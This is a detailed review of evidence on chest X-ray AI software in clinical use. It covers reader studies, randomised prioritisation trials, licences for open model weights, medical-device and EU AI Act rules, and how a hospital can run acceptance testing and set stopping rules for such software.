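A clinician who finds 80% of effusions without help might, with the software, report 90% of those it flags and 60% of those it misses. If the software's sensitivity is 90%, the combined sensitivity is 87%, which is better than the clinician alone but worse than the software alone. If the software's sensitivity is only 60% at a new hospital and the clinician trusts it as much as before, the combined sensitivity is 78%, which is worse than the clinician alone. With that level of trust, the software improves the clinician's sensitivity only if its own sensitivity is above about 67%.

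### Reader studies with and without software

In a reader study, clinicians read a fixed set of images with and without the software, and researchers compare both readings with a reference standard. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) ran an early large reader study, *Effect of a comprehensive deep-learning model on the accuracy of chest x-ray*, with 20 radiologists, 2,568 X-rays and a commercial model. The set contained more disease than usual, and the radiologists waited three months between readings. Their average AUROC over 127 findings rose from 0.713 to 0.808, and accuracy did not fall for any finding. The model alone scored 0.957, which suggests the radiologists rejected a lot of correct advice.

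Some of that gap may come from how people give their answers. If a radiologist answers only yes or no, a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95% give an AUROC of 0.725. A network with the same sensitivity and specificity at its threshold would have an AUROC of about 0.88 if its scores followed two normal distributions of equal width. Letting radiologists rate their confidence on a scale with a few levels reduces this disadvantage but does not remove it.

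In *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, 111 radiologists read 50 X-rays without software and then 50 others with it. Their average score rose from 597 to 619 and their reading time fell by about 40%. But the assisted images always came second, so practice or an easier second set could explain part of either change.

### Which radiologists benefit

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied individual readers by analysing 140 radiologists' readings of 324 cases from Stanford, with and without the predictions of the CheXpert network, a DenseNet-121. The radiologists gave a probability from 0 to 100 for each of 15 findings. Their error was the difference between that probability and the average given by five experienced chest radiologists, so a reader who answered 70 when the panel's average was 90 had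 an error of 20.

The software hardly changed the average error. When Yu and colleagues divided the radiologists into two groups by experience and specialty, the error fell by less than 0.1 points in both, and both confidence intervals included zero. The effect on individual radiologists ranged from an increase of 1.3 points to a decrease of 1.4, compared with unassisted errors of 6 to 14 points. The results were somewhat better when measured by AUROC, which rose by 0.02 to 0.07 among the more skilled readers. The network had been trained on Stanford's own X-rays, so the test conditions favoured it.

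Years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and familiarity with AI tools did not predict which radiologists would benefit from the software. Weaker readers did not reliably gain more either. Yu and colleagues found a strong link between weaker skill and greater improvement when they used the same unassisted readings to measure both, but no significant link when they measured them on separate images. Reusing the readings can make luck look like a benefit for weak readers, because a radiologist who happens to read one batch of images badly will probably do better on the next, with or without software.

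The network's errors were a better predictor of whether its output helped the radiologists. When its probability was within 20 points of the panel's, the radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, their error rose by 16.8 points, though this happened in only 371 of more than 176,000 predictions. Predictions that were 20 to 40 points too high increased the radiologists' error by 2.9 points, while predictions that were too low by the same amount reduced it by 2.7. This may be because the radiologists' own estimates were often too high, so a low prediction moved them towards the panel's answer. Yu and colleagues caution against inferring a psychological mechanism from this pattern, because they didn't control which cases received bad predictions.

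### When the software is wrong

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, made up the software's results so that they could control the errors. Radiologists read the same 90 X-rays in four sessions and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan for possible lung cancer. In three of the sessions, they saw results that they believed came from real software. The results were wrong for 12 of the X-rays. In one of these sessions, the researchers told the radiologists that the software's results would be deleted from the record. In another, a box marked anything labelled abnormal. The table covers only the 12 X-rays with wrong results.

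| Error by the radiologists | No software | Result kept | Result deleted | Result kept, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer that the software called normal | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| Ordered CT for a healthy patient whom the software called abnormal | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

The harm is clear, but its size is uncertain because only five radiologists remained in the analysis and four images had a false "normal" result, which gives 20 readings per session. The benefit of the box is also doubtful. A cancer that the software called normal had no box, so the box could help only indirectly, perhaps by reducing the attention needed for other images, as Bernstein and colleagues suggest. The session with boxes also always came last, after the radiologists had seen every X-ray three times.

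Experience may protect readers a little against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists saw suggestions that were wrong for 12 of 40 images. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. This does not contradict the findings of Yu and colleagues, because they averaged over good and bad predictions and did not measure resistance to bad ones separately. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points among all participants and by 9.6 among students.

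### When clinicians dismiss a correct flag

In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) tested how emergency physicians respond to correct output. They showed 231 physicians in Türkiye 20 X-rays, first without and then with the output of hChestXR, the commercial product that Basar and colleagues tested. The software was right on all 20. For small pneumothoraces, physicians first answered "no pneumothorax" 339 times. After seeing the software's flag, they ordered a CT scan in 211 of those cases and did not in the other 128.

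Some of those 128 physicians may have believed the flag but seen no need for CT. Cırıl and colleagues also report that the share of small pneumothoraces "captured" rose from 55% to 85%. But they counted a case as captured if the physician had recognised it at first or ordered a CT afterwards, so the share could not fall. About 30% of all responses were logically inconsistent. For example, some physicians saw a pneumothorax and then said that the software had made a scan unnecessary. In practice, physicians would also have to deal with false flags, which made up about half of the product's pneumothorax flags in Basar and colleagues' test.

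### Explanations and a biased model

Heatmaps might warn clinicians that a model is biased. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including the chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Everyone saw predictions from both an ordinary model and a deliberately biased one, and the researchers randomly chose who would also see heatmaps. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and whose heatmap highlighted irrelevant features such as low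 bone density.

| Model | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the clinicians' accuracy of 73.0% without a model. Heatmaps reduced the loss of accuracy caused by the biased model by 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Some protection is therefore possible, but even a 7.2-point reduction would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without a model.

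Explanations may still help when the model is sound. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Those who saw explanations had a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those who saw only the predictions. Both groups had the same disease detection rate, 90.4%, so if that rate is ordinary sensitivity, the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. The wider evidence is thin, and a 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight studies (16%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, predictions raised neurosurgeons' accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding heatmaps did not significantly improve it further.

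### Observations in routine practice

Clinicians may behave differently with real patients. *Assessment of the effect of a comprehensive chest radiograph deep learning model* (Jones, Danaher and colleagues, 2021) followed 11 Australian radiologists who used a commercial product based on Seah and colleagues' model for nearly six weeks. They read X-rays from 106 sites. The software showed its findings after the radiologist's first reading, and the radiologist recorded whether those findings made a significant difference.

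The radiologists reported significant changes to 92 of 2,972 reports (3.1%) and changes in patient management in 43 cases. Two lesions that they had missed and the software had flagged turned out to be lung cancer. They rejected at least one of the software's findings in 13% of cases. The rate of significant changes ranged from 0.6% to 11.8% between radiologists, and three of them accounted for 57 of the 92 changes. Those three may have missed more than their colleagues or defined "significant" more broadly, as Jones and colleagues left the definition to each radiologist.

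Nobody checked the reports against an independent reference, so the study doesn't show how many changes were correct or how often radiologists missed a finding because the software flagged nothing. Jones and colleagues think they underestimated the benefit, because radiologists would not admit every mistake. But radiologists may read less carefully the first time if they know that software will check their work, and the measured benefit would then include findings they would normally have made themselves. The product's developer funded the study and employed several of its authors.

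Software can avoid influencing the first reading if it runs only after the radiologist has signed the report. Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, tested a commercial system that works this way on 25,104 past X-rays from two Dutch hospitals. An image network looked for findings in the X-rays, a text labeller extracted findings from the reports, and the system flagged 5,289 disagreements between the two. A radiologist employed by the vendor dismissed all but 47, and the hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 as clinically relevant missed findings: 25 nodules or masses, six pneumothoraces and four consolidations.

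The system therefore raised about 150 disagreements for each confirmed miss. The vendor's radiologist spent about three seconds on each case and less than five hours in total, or roughly nine minutes per confirmed miss. The radiologist worked quickly and without earlier images, and so may have dismissed some real findings. The 35 confirmed misses, 0.14% of the X-rays, also exclude any findings that both the original radiologists and the software overlooked, so they do not measure how often the original radiologists missed disease.

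### 209 cancers without a comparison group

A much larger project ran commercial software on 494,688 routine X-rays at 41 hospitals in Poland, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Romania between January 2025 and August 2026. *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, 2026) reports the results, which the chief technology officer of the software company Carebot presented at a conference. Radiologists read the images, and an external panel also reviewed those the software had flagged. Follow-up of 4,288 selected examinations led to the diagnosis of 209 new cancers, or 0.42 per 1,000 X-rays. Of 189 patients with the necessary data, 45.5% were outside the 55 to 75 age range of the Czech screening programme.

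The project found cancers that nobody had diagnosed before the X-ray, but without a comparison group, we can't tell how many the software helped to find. Radiologists might have reported most of them anyway, and the external panel may have found others. How many cancers everyone missed is also unclear. The presenter pointed out that 44.1% of the newly diagnosed lung cancers were at stages I to III, compared with 29.3% of those in patients with known or previously treated cancer. The latter group is a poor comparison because their disease has often had more time to spread. To measure the software's contribution, the hospitals could have used it only on randomly chosen days, then compared how many cancers were diagnosed after X-rays taken with and without it.

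*A 178-clinical-center experiment of integrating AI solutions for lung pathology diagnosis* (Ibragimov, Arzamasov and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition in Moscow that ran software on X-rays from 178 centres without affecting the radiologists' work. The competition tested only the software, so despite its scale it provides no evidence about how radiologists read with the software's output. The systems' average AUROC was 0.88 in the qualifying tests and 0.75 in live operation.

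### Moving flagged X-rays to the front of the queue

LungIMPACT, a randomised trial at five NHS trusts, tested whether software could speed up the diagnosis of lung cancer. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 93,326 X-rays requested by general practitioners. A commercial product, qXR, analysed every X-ray, and its output was available to whoever wrote the report. On randomly chosen days, it also alerted staff to X-rays it classified as abnormal so that they could report those first. The table gives median times and the ratio of geometric means, where a ratio below 1 means that times were shorter with prioritisation.

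| Time from X-ray to | Without prioritisation | With prioritisation | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours | 0.85 (0.83–0.87) |
| Any later CT scan | 53 days | 53 days | 0.97 (0.93–1.02) |
| CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days | 1.00 (0.91–1.10) |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days | 0.98 (0.83–1.16) |
| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days | 1.00 (0.84–1.19) |

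Reports arrived about 13 hours sooner, but patients then waited for a CT scan as before. The median wait for a chest CT in England was 15 days in April 2025. In an earlier, smaller study by some of the same researchers, radiographers read X-rays immediately and could send patients for same-day CT, which cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 to 32 days. In LungIMPACT, only 172 patients had a CT on the day of the X-ray, 88 with prioritisation and 84 without. The queue of flagged images may also have been long. Reviewers judged the software's flag for lung opacity false on 11,284 X-rays, about 12% of the total, although some of these showed other abnormalities.

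Woznitza and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not add prioritisation for these patients. The evidence supports that advice, but not their claim that the trial conclusively showed no effect on time to diagnosis, because the confidence interval includes a reduction of 17%, or about eight days.

In the published counts, a higher proportion of patients had a CT within 14 days with prioritisation (1,452 of 42,833, or 3.4%) than without it (1,314 of 44,112, or 3.0%), but the researchers do not discuss this difference. Comparing median times only among patients scanned within 14 days cannot show whether more patients were scanned. Chance would rarely produce a difference this large if the patients were independent, but the trial randomised days instead of patients, and the researchers did not plan this comparison. More early scans would also help only if they found disease sooner, and the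 times to diagnosis do not clearly show that they did.

Non-randomised studies have reported more favourable results. Woznitza and colleagues cite a Scottish service where the mean time to treatment fell from 58 to 51 days, and an NHS trust where the time to CT fell from 6 to 3.6 days. Both also reorganised their services when they introduced the software, and the Scottish one added a radiologist. Another randomised study of prioritisation is under way in Glasgow, where the aim is a CT scan within 72 hours of the X-ray, according to *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, an evaluation of qXR in NHS Scotland.

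Since readers in both arms could see the software's output, LungIMPACT does not show whether seeing it makes their reports more accurate.

### Reporting normal X-rays without a radiologist

In autonomous reporting, the software itself reports the X-rays it classifies as normal, and radiologists read only the rest. LungIMPACT did not test this, but it gives some idea of the risk because Woznitza and colleagues followed patients whose X-rays the software had classified as normal. The table divides the 558 patients with lung cancer by the two readings.

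| Radiology report | Software | Patients with lung cancer | Median time to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 days |
| Normal | Abnormal | 53 | 106 days |
| Abnormal | Normal | 22 | 50 days |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 days |

The software classified 55 of these patients' X-rays as normal. Under autonomous reporting, 22 of the 55 would have received a normal report even though human readers considered their X-rays abnormal. That is about 2.5 in every 10,000 patients in the trial. The other 33 would have received the same report. But the people who read those 33 X-rays could see that the software had found nothing, and unaided readers might have caught some of the cancers.

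These figures are only a rough guide. A report counted as abnormal if it mentioned any finding, including one unrelated to the cancer, and a hospital could set a stricter threshold for clearing X-rays. The article omits the number of X-rays the software called normal, so readers cannot calculate the risk per cleared image or the amount of work saved.

A trial large enough to detect this harm would be hard to run. In LungIMPACT, 86 of the 558 patients with cancer had a normal radiology report, or about 9.9 per 10,000 of all patients in the trial. Adding the 22 to these 86 would raise the rate to 12.4 per 10,000. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that increase would need about 270,000 patients in each arm, roughly six times as many as LungIMPACT had in each arm.

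Open models are further from this use. In the benchmark by Xu and colleagues, the best model, set to 95% sensitivity for a given finding, cleared only 37% of the images without that finding. Calling an X-ray normal is harder, because the software has to rule out every finding at once.

### The LuAna trial in Brazil

Many X-rays never reach a radiologist, and software might help most where a general practitioner reads them alone. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* (Bueno da Silva, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of software for this setting in nine Brazilian cities. Its developers built the cloud-based software, LuAna, with the Brazilian Ministry of Health. LuAna checks for consolidation or opacity, pneumothorax, atelectasis, effusion and cardiomegaly, and gives a score for tuberculosis. The main outcome is the doctors' diagnostic accuracy,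 measured against thoracic radiologists' readings.

The trial has a stepped-wedge design. All the cities start without the software, and each switches to it in a randomly assigned month until all use it. Respiratory diseases vary with the season, so a difference between early and late months could be seasonal rather than an effect of the software. The researchers can avoid this problem by comparing cities with and without the software in the same month.

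After the switch, doctors record their own reading before they see the software's output, and can then revise it. This shows which answers the output changed and whether it made them better or worse. Comparing these first readings with those from the months without software could also show whether doctors read less carefully when they know help is coming.

The software's sensitivity was 100% for pneumothorax but 55% for atelectasis on 1,092 X-rays from outside its training data. Doctors who trusted it equally for both could therefore become better at detecting pneumothorax but worse at detecting atelectasis. Bueno da Silva and colleagues planned to collect data from January to September 2026 and expect to publish the results by January 2027.

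### What carries over to open models

Most of this evidence comes from studies of commercial products, including both Australian studies, the Dutch double reading, the project in Central and Eastern Europe, the Turkish simulation and LungIMPACT. Yu and colleagues used a research network with the same basic design as many open models, while Jabbour and colleagues used models built for their experiment. Bernstein and colleagues used no model. None of these studies tested X-Raydar, Ark+ or TorchXRayVision's networks.

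The results about people probably apply to open models too, because clinicians in the experiments followed invented advice that they believed came from software, so the effect does not depend on a particular network. A faster report will not shorten a wait for CT, whoever developed the software. But the number of missed findings or unnecessary scans depends on how often the model is wrong, and a hospital can't learn that from a study of another product. About half or more of the flags were false in Chapagai and colleagues' tests, whereas the Australian radiologists rejected only 5% of the critical findings their product displayed. Readers who follow wrong flags would make many more mistakes with output like that in Chapagai and colleagues' tests.

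Yu and colleagues recommend measuring how each radiologist responds to the software on representative cases before deciding who should use it. A hospital with an open model can run this test using its own X-rays and thresholds. The test set should include enough of the model's mistakes to show whether the radiologists notice them.

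## From published weights to clinical use

Anyone can download X-Raydar's weights in minutes. A hospital has to read the licence, work out who is legally responsible for the software and test it on local patients before using its scores in patient care.

### What the licences allow

X-Raydar's developers also run a website where researchers can upload X-rays and receive a report. The terms of the University of Warwick's *X-Raydar Online* rule out clinical and commercial use and limit each account to 20 studies. That is too few for a useful local test, so a hospital would have to install the downloadable version, which the developers offer only for non-clinical evaluation. According to AuntMinnie, the developers noted that practitioners had few free systems they could use with their own data to speed up deployment. The X-Raydar project page suggests using the system to prioritise urgent cases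 or as an automated second reader, but a hospital may use the release only to test whether these uses would work.

Other open models have looser licences. TorchXRayVision uses Apache 2.0, according to ecosyste.ms' *TorchXRayVision*. This licence lets users modify the software and sell products based on it, but provides no warranty. It covers copyright and patents, so it gives no assurance that the model is good enough to use on patients. It also doesn't settle whether restrictions on training data, such as the MIMIC-CXR user agreement, apply to weights trained on those data.

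The same model can have different licences on different websites. Microsoft's *RAD-DINO* has the permissive MIT licence on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, but a page in Microsoft's Azure catalogue, last updated in April 2025, lists it under a research licence. A hospital should therefore keep a copy of the licence that came with the model files it uses. TLAIM's *TAIX-Ray*, another open chest X-ray model, has a licence that forbids commercial use, so it is unclear whether a private hospital that charges for X-rays may use it.

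Google's *CXR Foundation* describes an encoder trained on 821,544 chest X-rays from the US and India. Google calls its medical models open-weight, not open-source, because it has not released all the code that produced the weights (Google's *Frequently asked questions*). Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* prohibit any use that could lead a regulator to treat Google as the manufacturer of a medical device, but they don't ban clinical use outright. Users must also cover Google's costs if their use of the model injures someone. Google can end the agreement if it reasonably decides that a regulator might consider it the manufacturer, and the user must then delete every copy of the model. A hospital could therefore lose a working service for reasons unrelated to the model's accuracy.

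### Who counts as the manufacturer

In the US, the EU and the UK, whether software is a medical device depends mainly on its intended purpose. The same classifier is research software when a student runs it to compare training methods, but a medical device when a hospital runs it to help diagnose patients. Regulators can infer the purpose from promotional material as well as formal instructions, so a "research only" notice may not protect developers who also advertise clinical uses.

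US law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation, but not software that analyses medical images. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counts anyone who designs, assembles or processes a finished device as its manufacturer. That could include a hospital that combines open weights with its own thresholds and display. FDA rules exempt licensed practitioners from registration if they make or alter devices solely for their own practice, but it is unclear how far this covers a hospital that installs a classifier for all its clinicians. A company selling such a classifier usually needs 510(k) clearance, which requires showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market.

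The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) defines the manufacturer as whoever makes a device, or has it made, and markets it under their own name. Diagnostic software generally needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks the manufacturer's evidence and quality system, before it can carry the CE mark required for sale. Hospitals can make and use their own devices without this assessment, but they must run a quality system, document the design and performance, and review experience from clinical use. They can't transfer these devices to another legal entity.

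Hospitals must also justify why no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs at an appropriate level of performance. This is a serious obstacle for chest X-rays because many certified products exist. The regulation doesn't list price as a justification. A hospital would have a stronger case if it could show that its own model detected a finding in local patients better than certified products did.

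The Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which apply in Great Britain, are based on older European directives, while Northern Ireland follows the current EU rules. The UK regulator, the MHRA, has treated devices that a hospital makes and uses within one legal entity as not placed on the market, so the 2002 regulations largely do not apply to them. An NHS trust in Great Britain might therefore be able to adapt an open classifier for its own patients without certification, but this exemption would not cover supplying the classifier to another trust.

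Whatever exemption applies, Microsoft tells users of its medical models that they are solely responsible for checking outputs, complying with the law and obtaining approvals. A hospital that uses open weights clinically takes on much of the work that a manufacturer would normally do.

### When the EU AI Act applies to medical devices

The EU AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. X-ray software falls into this category if it is a medical device that needs a notified body's assessment. The duties apply to such devices from 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The EU postponed them by a year in an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Cooley reports. One reason was a lack of technical standards. By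 October 2026, only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

According to the European Parliament's summary of the amendment to the EU AI Act, AI covered by product-safety law has until August 2028 to comply, while stand-alone systems used for purposes listed in the Act, such as recruitment, have until 2 December 2027. News coverage can give the wrong impression of the deadline. For example, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027.

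The high-risk duties apply once someone places a model on the market or puts it into service as a high-risk system. Publishing it under a free and open-source licence does not by itself trigger them. An organisation that repurposes a model for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties. A classifier made under the MDR's in-house exemption may not count as high-risk, because no notified body assesses it.

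The 2028 date could still change. The European Commission proposed a reform of the MDR in December 2025, which was still under debate in September 2026, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. The TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organisations with a financial interest in the outcome, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act. RAPS reported in *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* that the European Parliament's health committee has largely kept the Commission's proposal.

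### Benefits and risks of open weights

Public weights let outsiders test a model without the developer's permission. Xu and colleagues needed this access to compare ten models on the same images and discover X-Raydar's unexplained low scores. Hospitals can also adjust a model's thresholds or train a new output layer on local labels. CXR Foundation is designed for such adaptation, though Google warns that it may not work well for countries, patients or X-ray machines missing from its training data.

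Cost is another argument for openness. A DenseNet-121's 7 million weights take up about 28 megabytes, and an ordinary computer can run the network. This could help a hospital that can't afford a commercial product. But the hospital would still have to pay people to label images, connect the software to its archive and monitor the results. A hospital without a radiologist may also have nobody to catch the software's mistakes.

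The main risk is that nobody maintains the model. Manufacturers of certified products must investigate serious incidents, report them to regulators and correct or recall faulty versions. But academic developers may have moved to other work by the time someone finds a fault, and they usually don't know which hospitals run their model. A warning on the project page reaches only people who check it. If one hospital misses a pneumothorax because of a software fault, others using the same weights may never learn of the fault.

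Two hospitals can also run different software under the same name. The PyPI page for *TorchXRayVision* lists seven sets of weights for one DenseNet design, trained on different data. Each set returns 18 scores, but only the set trained on the combined data has a trained output for every finding. A hospital that chose the CheXpert weights would still see a score for hernia, but the score would be meaningless because CheXpert has no hernia label.

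Preprocessing can also differ without anyone noticing. The library rescales pixel values to between −1,024 and 1,024, and the user has to supply the highest possible value in the original image, which is 255 for an 8-bit image. If the user instead enters 4,095, the maximum for a 12-bit image, the brightest pixel becomes −896 instead of 1,024. The network then receives an almost uniformly dark image but still returns 18 plausible-looking scores.

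### Seven commercial products on the same 5,235 patients

To test whether buying a certified product is safer, Maiter and colleagues ran seven commercial products on X-rays from 5,235 patients in Sheffield, 72 of whom had lung cancer with a tumour visible on the X-ray. All seven had the European CE mark, and one, qXR, also had FDA clearance, according to Hall (2026), in *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals ‘Significant Variability’ with AI CXR Software*.

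| Measure | Lowest of the seven | Highest of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 20.8% | 77.8% |
| Specificity | 58.9% | 98.4% |
| Precision | 1.5% | 28.4% |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The least sensitive product found 15 of the 72 cancers and the most sensitive found 56. Their 95% confidence intervals, 13% to 32% and 67% to 86%, don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The radiologists originally reported a tumour in about 60% of the patients with visible cancer. According to AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection*, three products found more of the cancers than the radiologists did and four found fewer.

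Different thresholds explain only part of the variation. Even at the lowest specificity, which would have produced about 2,120 false alarms among the 5,163 patients without a visible cancer, a product with a precision of 1.5% would have made no more than about 33 correct flags. At least one product therefore missed more than half of the cancers while raising over 900 false alarms.

Products also used different labels. One outlined a tumour but called it a collapsed segment of lung, and another labelled two nodules as infection. A clinician might have recognised the cancer from the outline or been misled by the label. Maiter and colleagues tested the software alone, at one hospital and on images from one X-ray system, so the products might rank differently elsewhere.

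Other evidence suggests that certified products are not interchangeable. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* compares two commercial products on 1,707 X-rays, with CT as the reference. One was more sensitive for fractures, nodules and effusions, while the other was more specific. Buyers often can't look up such differences. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists in Europe ramp up testing of AI* cites a review that found no scientific evidence on performance for two-thirds of CE-marked AI products, although that finding predates the Sheffield comparison. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence had also found too little evidence to support routine use, according to EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models*.

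Maiter and colleagues tested no open models, so their results are not evidence that an open model is as accurate as a commercial one. A certified product comes with a company that is responsible for it, which is an advantage when something goes wrong. But certification does not guarantee a particular sensitivity, so a hospital needs to test a purchased product too.

Foundation models have started to reach the market through the same route. Hall (2026) reported in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* that DeepHealth's Chest XRay received 510(k) clearance in September 2026 to help clinicians find abnormalities such as nodules and pneumothorax. The company built it on its own foundation model and calls it one of the first such chest X-ray products with FDA clearance. The clearance covers DeepHealth's finished product, but not open encoders such as RAD-DINO or the classifiers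 that hospitals build on them.

### Reproducing a result and checking the inputs

A local acceptance test checks whether software works well enough for one stated use at one hospital. Software that passes still needs any legally required approval, but failure is a good reason not to seek it. The order of the steps matters because an installation error would make all the later measurements misleading.

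The hospital should start by reproducing a published result. TorchXRayVision's PyPI page lists the scores for the library's sample image, including 0.660 for cardiomegaly and 0.403 for effusion. An installation with the same weights and preprocessing should return almost exactly these numbers. The hospital can run the same check on X-Raydar with its 979 released examinations, and this step is essential because X-Raydar's scores are disputed. Staff should also record the software version and a checksum (a short code that changes if the file changes) for the weights. They can then repeat the test after every update.

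Next, they should check the hospital's own images in the form the network receives, after cropping and resizing. A few dozen from each X-ray machine are enough to see whether bone is white, the lungs are fully in the frame and the pixel values cover the expected range. They should also test that the system rejects unsuitable images, such as side views and children's X-rays.

### Silent running and the number of images

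In a silent run, the software scores new X-rays but clinicians don't see the output. Stored images are quicker to collect, but a silent run also shows how many X-rays never reach the software, how long results take and how many flags clinicians would get each day. The hospital must decide beforehand what to do if the software flags a pneumothorax that the report does not mention. A second radiologist could review urgent disagreements after the first has signed the report, as in the Dutch double-reading study.

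The run has to last long enough to include a reasonable number of patients with the finding. For software that detects 80% of them, the table shows the 95% Wilson interval for sensitivity and the average number of images needed.

| Images with the finding | 95% interval for sensitivity | Total images at 1% prevalence | Total images at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 61–91% | 2,500 | 250 |
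| 50 | 67–89% | 5,000 | 500 |
| 100 | 71–87% | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 74–85% | 20,000 | 2,000 |

With 50 positive images, a measured sensitivity of 80% is compatible with a true value from 67% to 89%. At 1% prevalence, a hospital would need about 5,000 images to get 50 positives on average, or about four months of images at the Munich clinic described earlier. Because the number of positives varies by chance, the hospital would need about 6,200 images to be 95% sure of getting at least 50.

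For a finding present in one image in 1,000, the average rises to 50,000 images. Few hospitals could test all 37 of X-Raydar's findings this way. A hospital could more realistically choose a few common or urgent findings, test those properly and hide the other scores from clinicians.

Reading 5,000 images for the reference standard is also a lot of work. Reviewing only the images on which the software or the original report noted the finding takes less work, but it hides cases that both missed. Suppose there are 300 such images, and radiologists confirm the finding in 48, of which the software had flagged 40. Its sensitivity appears to be 40/48, or 83%, but the true figure is lower if the software and the report missed any of the same cases.

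The radiologists then read a random 500 of the other 4,700 images and find one more case. Each image in this sample represents 9.4 images, so the estimated number of cases rises from 48 to about 57, and sensitivity falls to 70%. This estimate is very uncertain because it depends so heavily on one image, but it is better than the 83%, which is right only if there were no other missed cases. A larger random sample would make it more precise.

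### Thresholds, patient groups and stopping rules

Once the silent run has produced enough labelled images, the hospital can set its thresholds and, if necessary, recalibrate the scores. Diagnostic Imaging reports that Andersen and colleagues, who tested several AI tools, also say a threshold may need changing after installation. The best threshold depends on how the software is used. Software that sends patients straight to CT needs high precision, but more false flags are acceptable when the software helps radiologists notice missed tumours.

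The hospital needs separate sets of images for setting the threshold and for testing it. At 1% prevalence, getting 50 positive images in each set takes about 10,000 images in total.

The hospital should then measure sensitivity and false alarms separately for the patient groups it chose in advance, and for bedside and standing X-rays. If the 50 positive test images are split equally between women and men, each group has only 25, and a sensitivity of 80% in either group would have a confidence interval from 61% to 91%. A large gap between groups would be a reason to delay clinical use and collect more cases.

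Before clinicians see any output, the hospital needs written rules for switching the software off and a named person authorized to do so. Some events should stop it immediately, such as an unexplained change in the weights' checksum or a batch of images with black and white reversed. After others, such as a new X-ray machine or a drift-monitoring alarm, the hospital could return the software to silent running until staff have repeated the relevant tests.

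A hospital needs a numerical rule to detect a gradual loss of accuracy. Suppose the software had a sensitivity of 80% in the acceptance test. The hospital checks each new group of 50 confirmed cases and stops using the software if it detected 34 or fewer of them. If the true sensitivity is still 80%, the hospital would stop using it unnecessarily about 3% of the time. The chance of stopping is about 90% if sensitivity has fallen to 60%, but only about 43% if it has fallen to 70%. At 1% prevalence, the Munich clinic would need about four months to collect each group of 50.
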